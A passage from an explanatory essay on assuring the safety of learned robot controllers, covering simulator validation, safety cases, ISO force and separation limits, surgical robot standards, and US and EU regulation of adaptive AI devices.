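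The slower simulator overestimated how often attempts succeeded, for example by showing a needle snap into a gripper that had missed it. When Zbinden and colleagues trained it only on successful demonstrations, the overestimate rose from 14 to 33 points, based on people's judgments of the videos. A simulator apparently has to be trained on failures to predict them. In a small test on gallbladders, a version of SRT-H succeeded in 8 of 9 simulated attempts and 7 of 9 real ones. This is encouraging, but nine attempts are far too few to establish the simulator's accuracy.

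Outside surgery, *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations on four manipulation tasks, again with slightly higher scores in simulation. In all three papers, the developers tested their own simulators.

These simulations are accurate enough to help choose which of several policies to test on a real robot, but not to certify a failure rate. An error of 12 or 15 percentage points is over a hundred times larger than a failure rate of one in a thousand, and millions of simulated runs would only measure the failure rate in the simulator more precisely. The comparisons also concern task success, and a generated video contains no forces, so it can't show whether the instrument pulled too hard.

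### Combining proof and tests in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. This lets a developer prove the parts that are small enough and test the rest.

For example, Corsi and colleagues divide their policy between a large network that processes images and a small network that can be verified. The small network receives distances from a laser scanner and a list of numbers from the large network, each between −1 and 1. The proof must hold for every possible list, so it remains valid regardless of the large network's output. In the version with a vision-language-action model, the verifier certified 91% of the small network's possible inputs. For the rest, a separate check replaces any unsafe movement. In 100 simulated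 runs for each of three training seeds, the check cut the violation rate from 2.7% to zero, but task success fell from 80% to 68%.

The certificate is partly statistical. It gives 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. If the robot spends much of its time in the unsafe part, violations could occur much more than 0.5% of the time.

The proof also covers only scanner readings, so the robot could still hit an obstacle that the scanner misses. In the simulated indoor tests, the scanner has 11 rays across 180 degrees. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring rays are about 31 cm apart at a distance of 1 metre, and a chair leg could stand between them. Only tests can show how often that happens. In tests of a related version on a real robot, there were no collisions in 18 runs with the check, while 28% of runs without it had collisions. However, 18 runs without a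 collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of 15%.

A safety case for a surgical arm could have the same structure. Suppose the overall claim is that the instrument's tip stays out of the no-go zone around an artery. A proof shows that the filter achieves this if the tracker locates the artery to within 5 mm and the arm follows its commands to within 1 mm. Tests then have to show how often those two conditions fail. If the tracker exceeds its limit in at most one operation in 1,000 and the arm in at most one in 10,000, the tip enters the zone in at most 1.1 operations per 1,000. This bound holds even if the two failures are related, and it has at least 90% confidence if each test result has 95% confidence.

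The overall safety assurance can't be stronger than its weakest evidence, which here is the evidence that the tracker is accurate. But the proof makes that evidence easier to collect. A team can run the tracker on recordings of thousands of past operations and compare its output with positions that surgeons have marked, without moving an instrument. The team has to count operations rather than video frames as independent samples, because frames from one patient are not independent. If the team retrains the policy, the proof and the tracker tests remain valid as long as the new policy doesn't move the camera or the tissue in ways that don't appear in the recordings.

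## What do safety standards and regulators require?

Separate safety hardware enforces some limits on a robot arm regardless of what its policy commands. The standards give formulas and numbers for these limits on factory arms, but leave most of the numbers for surgical robots to the manufacturer. Regulators add requirements for the learned component, and in Europe the most specific of these apply only from 2028.

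Companies usually follow standards voluntarily, but regulators often accept compliance with a standard as evidence that a product meets the law.

### Stopping the arm before it reaches someone

The main standard for industrial arms is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 covers the arm itself but excludes medical robots. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats the arm as an incomplete machine because its dangers depend on the tool and the task. Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that build arms into working cells, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. The current edition of Part 1 dates from 5 February 2025. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that it requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required only a few.

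The most basic safety function is the protective stop. When a gate switch or a safety-rated scanner detects someone too close, a safety controller halts the arm. It can cut the power and let the brakes clamp, or slow the arm with the motors before cutting the power. It can also keep the motors powered and check that the arm stays still, which allows a quick restart. Before restarting a learned controller, the software should discard the rest of the interrupted action chunk, which depends on an image from before the stop, and start from a new image.

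Speed and separation monitoring lets a person share a space with a moving arm, as long as the arm can always stop before the two meet. The 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 gives the minimum distance as

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

where v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, T_r is the time the safety system needs to react, and T_s is the time the arm needs to stop. B is the distance the arm covers while braking, C is how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions. Control Design reports that the new ISO 10218 has absorbed the specification's requirements.

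Suppose an arm moves towards a worker at 1 metre per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm needs another 0.3 seconds to stop. If the system doesn't measure the worker's speed, it has to use 1.6 metres per second for that speed.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Worker walks until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Arm moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
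| Arm brakes steadily | 1 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 |
| Reach before detection | Assumed | 0.20 |
| Position errors | Assumed | 0.06 |
| Minimum distance | | 1.15 |

More than half of the distance comes from the worker's movement. If the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second and has equally strong brakes, the minimum distance falls to 0.57 metres, mainly because the arm stops sooner and the worker has less time to approach.

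The formula also gives a longer minimum distance when a network responds slowly. If the stop depended on a vision-language-action model that took 321 milliseconds to respond, like the one mentioned earlier, the distance would grow from 1.15 to 1.72 metres, even if the model detected every person.

### How hard may a robot touch a person?

Power and force limiting allows contact but caps its force. ISO/TS 15066 gives limits for 12 regions of the body. A robot may press steadily on a hand with up to 140 newtons, or hit it briefly with up to 280. For the face, the limit is 65 newtons, with no higher allowance for a brief impact. A steady force just below SafeVLA-Bench's 200-newton threshold would therefore exceed the limits for both the hand and the face.

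A second set of limits covers pressure, because the same force does more harm through a narrow edge. The limit for steady pressure on the back of the weaker hand is 190 newtons per square centimetre. An edge with an area of half a square centimetre reaches that limit at 95 newtons, well below the force limit. The pressure limits come from a study that measured when pressure became painful for 100 adult volunteers, so they mark the onset of pain rather than injury.

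To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the body part as a mass on a spring. The highest permitted speed is

v = F / √(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body

where F is the limit for a brief impact, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_robot and m_body are the moving masses. For a robot with a moving mass of 10 kilograms, the specification's figures give about 1.4 metres per second for a free hand and 0.6 for the chest, although the force limit is 280 newtons for both. A light hand moves out of the way, while the chest counts as 40 kilograms. If there is a fixture behind the hand, the hand can't move away and the steady limit of 140 newtons applies.

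The safety controller enforces a speed limit. If the learned policy commands 2 metres per second towards someone's chest, the arm has to slow down or stop.

### Why a network rarely does the safety controller's job

ISO 13849 grades safety functions by how often they fail dangerously, meaning that they don't work when someone needs them.

| Performance level | Fewer than one dangerous failure per |
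|---|---|
| a | 10,000 hours |
| b | 100,000 hours |
| c | about 330,000 hours |
| d | 1 million hours |
| e | 10 million hours |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required performance level d by default. An arm that runs 6,000 hours a year and only just meets level d would lose a given safety function about once every 170 years.

Engineers reach such rates with duplicate hardware that tests itself. Suppose either of two channels can stop the arm, each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and a daily test finds any failure. Independent failures would then disable both channels on the same day about twice per billion hours. But if 2% of failures affect both channels at once, for example through a shared power supply, those shared faults add 200 dangerous failures per billion hours. The pair still reaches level d, but shared faults cause nearly all the remaining risk.

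Neural networks fit ISO 13849 badly. A relay fails because it wears out, and its manufacturer can supply a failure rate. A network that overlooks a worker in an unusual coat has no broken part, and a second network trained on the same images may overlook the same worker. The standard also calls for engineers to write a specification for safety software and check the software against it, but nobody can specify what a person looks like in pixels. Testing is an impractical substitute because demonstrating performance level d would take about three million failure-free hours.

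Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in functional safety, separates AI that makes decisions inside a safety function from AI that only affects how often the safety function has to act. A learned policy controlling an arm that has a certified stop is in the second category, but how often the stop has to act can matter a lot. Suppose the stop fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. It will fail about once in 10,000 hours if the policy moves the arm toward a person ten times an hour, but about once in 2.4 million hours if the policy does so once in 24 hours of operation.

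The technical report gives guidance but doesn't set requirements. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have been working on a specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still a draft in 2025.

### What the factory limits leave out

The force limits are set for fairly blunt contact. Under a pressure limit of 190 newtons per square centimetre, a one-square-millimetre screwdriver tip could press with only 1.9 newtons, which is far too little to drive a screw. Integrators therefore have to shield sharp tools or keep people away from them.

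They also have to assess the part in the gripper, which is harder with a learned policy because the robot may hold each part differently. When it picks metal brackets out of a bin, for example, a sharp edge may point at a worker even if the arm stays within its force limit and the engineer assumed the edge would always face inwards.

None of these limits protects the product. A steady force of 140 newtons is acceptable on a hand but could crack a circuit board. The safety controller won't intervene if the policy installs the wrong part or overtightens a screw, as long as the arm moves slowly and nobody is near.

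Stopping can also create a hazard, because a legged robot falls over when it loses power. ISO has started work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

### Surgery has no equivalent table of forces

A surgical robot can't be kept away from people, because its instruments have to touch the patient. The standard for surgical robots is IEC 80601-2-77, first published in 2019. It adapts IEC 60601, the general standard for electrical medical equipment, to robots that surgeons operate.

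The manufacturer has to identify the robot's essential performance, meaning the functions whose loss would put the patient at unacceptable risk, and show that no single fault causes such a loss. For example, if a position sensor fails, the arm might have to detect the failure and hold still. A policy that steers towards the wrong duct may have no fault in this sense, because every component works as designed. The manufacturer has to cover such errors in its broader risk analysis, which follows ISO 14971.

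IEC 80601-2-77 has no table of permitted tissue forces comparable to the limits for factory workers, and it would be hard to write one because the forces vary widely between surgical tasks. In *Surgical Forces and Tactile Perception during Retinal Microsurgery* (1999), Gupta, Jensen and de Juan found that three-quarters of the forces they measured on the retina were below 7.5 millinewtons. A limit of 1 newton would leave ample room to lift the artificial flap in the retraction experiment, where the expert averaged 0.14 newtons, but it would be more than 130 times as large as most of those retinal forces.

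Contact area and duration also matter. A force of 1 newton exerts a pressure of 50 kilopascals through jaws of 20 square millimetres, but 1,000 kilopascals through an edge of 1 square millimetre. Bowel that tolerates a grip for a few seconds may lose its blood supply if the jaws stay closed for minutes. Inflamed tissue may tear sooner than healthy tissue.

A surgical robot would need separate force limits for each tissue, instrument and phase of the operation, and a reliable way to identify the tissue between its jaws. If a neural network identifies the tissue, the force limit depends on learned software.

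### Who makes the decisions?

Yang's six levels of autonomy describe how surgeon and robot share the work.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The instrument copies the surgeon's hand movements |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon steers, and software keeps the tool out of a no-go zone |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The surgeon marks a seam, and the robot stitches it |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan, the surgeon approves it, and the robot carries it out |
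| 4 | High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions while a surgeon supervises |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot performs the whole operation without a surgeon |

Few robots on the market are above level 1. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, classified 49 robots the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. They put 86% at level 1, the lowest on their version of the scale, and 6% at level 3. Granados and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, describe one robot that performs a task by itself, the AquaBeam system, which removes prostate tissue inside boundaries the surgeon has drawn.

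SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, is hard to assign to a level of autonomy. It chose its own next steps and corrected its own mistakes, which goes beyond level 2, but it handled only one phase of the operation, on organs that people had prepared.

The autonomy levels describe who makes the decisions, not how much harm an error can do, so a level 2 robot that stitches beside an artery may be more dangerous than a level 4 robot that only moves the camera. The levels also have no direct legal force in the United States, where the FDA classifies devices by intended use and risk.

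### American review and planned updates

Most surgical robots in the United States are class II (moderate-risk) devices, according to Granados and colleagues. They reach the market by one of two routes. In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that the robot is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, called the predicate. The de novo route is for new kinds of devices with no predicate.

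A learned controller makes it harder to show that a surgical robot is substantially equivalent to an existing device, as the FDA's 510(k) pathway requires. The new device may use different technology only if that doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A policy that decides where to cut raises questions that didn't arise for a robot that copies a surgeon's hand movements, so the de novo route or the stricter class III approval process looks more appropriate.

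Granados and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which manufacturers add significant features step by step and claim equivalence each time. They cite a study in which most recalls of AI-enabled devices involved recently authorised products with poor clinical validation, often cleared through the 510(k) route. The poor validation is more worrying than the link to 510(k), which is weaker evidence against the route than it seems because most AI-enabled devices come to market that way.

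Manufacturers also have to deal with the FDA when they change a device. A significant change normally requires a new submission, which could delay even a retrained policy that fixes a known fault. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in the original submission. FDA guidance from December 2024 describes three parts for AI-enabled devices:

- a description of the planned changes
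- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission, provided each one passes the agreed tests. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. A plan for a gallbladder robot could cover retraining on more gallbladders, but not a move to appendix operations.

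The tests can still be burdensome. Suppose the plan requires 95% confidence that a serious error occurs in fewer than 1 in 100 runs on phantoms. Each new version then needs 299 runs without a serious error. A manufacturer that updated the policy every month would need nearly 3,600 runs a year, and those runs would cover only errors that a phantom can reveal.

### European rules for surgical robots

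Surgical robots in the European Union fall under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021. An independent organisation called a notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical evidence. The manufacturer generally has to go back to the notified body for changes that could affect safety or performance, and retraining a policy that moves an instrument could easily be such a change. *Surgery 4.0*, a French proposal for introducing AI into operating rooms in stages, argues that the MDR was made for devices that do not change.

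The AI Act will add duties. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and if that product legally requires third-party assessment. Most surgical robots with a learned controller should meet both conditions. Manufacturers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, check their training data, keep logs, enable human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness, though the Act doesn't set a maximum failure rate.

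These duties were due to apply to products in August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices |
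| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) still gives August 2028 as the deadline for medical devices. It says the dates are fixed regardless of when standards appear, so companies shouldn't expect a further delay.

The omnibus also clarified an exemption for older designs. If the first unit of a robot model reaches the market before August 2028, the manufacturer can keep selling that model without meeting the new high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. The MDR still applies. The exemption gives manufacturers a reason to launch early, and it might discourage useful updates if retraining counts as a significant change, which the omnibus doesn't specify.

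For systems already under the high-risk rules, the AI Act has a provision similar to the American plans. Changes that the manufacturer specified in advance and that were part of the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification.

### European rules for factory arms

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. Until then, a 2006 directive covers industrial arms.

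The Regulation addresses machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and some autonomy. Their control systems must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. They must also record data on safety-related decisions and allow people to correct the machine at all times. For a learned controller, an enforced boundary outside the policy is therefore advisable, since training alone has not kept robots within their limits.

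Some products also need a third-party assessment. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of such products, including safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A network that stops the arm when it detects a hand could be in this category. A policy that only moves parts, while conventional hardware handles safety, would probably not be, because it doesn't perform a safety function. The manufacturer could normally assess that robot itself. This gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep networks out of safety functions.

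The Regulation is less clear about a network that stops learning before sale. Intertek (2025) points out that it has no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek thinks most machine-learning components will need the stricter treatment, because they remain unpredictable after training ends. It is a testing company and may earn money from such assessments. Its safety argument is reasonable, since a frozen network can still respond unexpectedly to a new image. But in ordinary language, a network with fixed weights doesn't evolve, and a court or the European Commission could prefer this narrower reading.

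Official guidance was also incomplete in the months before the Regulation was due to apply. IBF Solutions, a company that advises on machine safety, described the available chapters of the Commission's guide as drafts that could still change.

The omnibus removed most of the AI Act's direct duties for machinery and told the Commission to write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that this should spare manufacturers from having the same component assessed twice. It adds that the actual level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes. Manufacturers therefore have to meet the general safety requirements from January 2027 without yet knowing all the requirements for AI.

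The AI Act will still determine which of these systems count as high-risk, and the European Union changed its definition of a safety component. The definition excludes AI used only for automation or convenience in ways unrelated to safety. But AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the manufacturer intended it for. A policy that swings a 10-kilogram part past a worker could qualify. The manufacturer might argue that a certified speed limit prevents injury even when the policy fails, which would be a strong argument for a blunt plastic part but a weak one for a blade.

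Factories that retrain a policy on site may take on legal duties. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, notes that the Regulation defines "substantial modification" and requires those who modify machinery to assess the risk. Digital changes can count as substantial modifications. If a factory's unplanned retraining created a new hazard that called for additional guards, the factory could take on the manufacturer's legal duties. The safety assessment might take much longer than recording an hour of demonstrations for the retraining.

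### Should a policy keep learning after approval?

Regulators have mostly dealt with software that stays the same between updates. Granados and colleagues report that the vast majority of FDA-authorised AI software has locked weights and needs another review if the manufacturer changes them. They expect future surgical robots to learn from operations and adapt to individual surgeons and patients.

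There are good reasons to allow this. A locked policy can't adjust to a new camera or unfamiliar anatomy, and hospitals may have to keep using a robot with a known fault while an update goes through review. *Robotic-assisted beating heart surgery* describes robots that could learn to follow the motion of an individual patient's heart during the operation. The American plans and the AI Act both allow changes after approval, so the review's claim that no regulatory framework yet exists for such continuously learning algorithms is somewhat too strong. But both require the manufacturer to specify the changes in advance, which is hard to do for a robot that learns during surgery.

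The argument for locking is that test results apply only to the version tested. If a hospital performs 300 operations a year and its robot learns from each one, the hospital will use 300 versions a year. Testing each version with 299 runs would take about 90,000 runs a year. Robots in different hospitals would also come to behave differently, so a surgeon's experience with one might be a poor guide to another.

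*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* is a white paper from a committee of SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons. It lists performance drift in adaptive algorithms among the main regulatory problems. It also stresses that surgical systems, unlike diagnostic ones, guide irreversible actions in real time. With a diagnostic system, a doctor can question a doubtful scan result before treating the patient. The committee proposes three risk classes that fit the existing FDA routes.

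For now, the safest compromise is to collect data while the robot is in use, retrain and test the policy elsewhere, and then release it as a new locked version. Continuous learning would be easier to defend if fixed limits outside the policy prevented serious injury regardless of what the policy had learned. Such limits largely exist for contact with people in factories, but in surgery they depend on locating and recognising living tissue.

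### The reforms proposed in *Frontiers in Science*

Granados and colleagues argue in *Frontiers in Science* (7 May 2026) that robots with more autonomy may have to move from class II to class III, and they want regulators to re-examine the 510(k) route. For adaptive devices, they propose standard protocols for updates and validation, along with spot checks, audit trails and automatic tests for declining performance.

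They also want clinical trials to use common measures of accuracy, error and reliability, and to test how well surgical teams work with the robot. They would also rely more on simulated trials. Trials on the surgical simulators discussed earlier could help screen designs but not certify a failure rate.

The incident-reporting proposals would be easier to put into practice. Granados and colleagues want databases such as the FDA's MAUDE, which collects reports of device problems, to add categories for changes in a model's performance, unstable algorithms and security weaknesses. For learned controllers, recording the software version and peak force would also help. Without these records, investigators may be unable to tell whether an injury followed an update or whether the same policy pulled too hard elsewhere.

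Granados and colleagues rely heavily on human control. They suggest that AI should offer the surgeon several next steps, each with an estimated chance of success, and let the surgeon choose. This could work for decisions that take seconds or minutes, but not for responding to a brief spike in force. They also cite evidence that people working with AI do better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. Human supervision therefore needs testing like any other safeguard.

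The journal published short replies alongside the article by Granados and colleagues. Zorawar Singh and Louis Kavoussi, of Northwell Health in the United States, think that AI could standardise surgery and improve outcomes. They want safeguards so that surgeons can keep innovating and develop the judgement needed to oversee autonomous systems. A surgeon who rarely operates by hand may be least prepared when the robot hands over control during a complication. The journal also announced a reply by Michail Koutentakis and colleagues, who call for international coordination on accountability, transparency and equity.

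Russell Taylor, of Johns Hopkins University, argues that surgeon and robot need a shared understanding of the situation and clear communication of what the surgeon intends. He also wants to use models of the individual patient to keep the robot within protective boundaries. Such a boundary could constrain the robot regardless of what its policy had learned, but someone would have to show that the boundary stays in the right place as the tissue moves.
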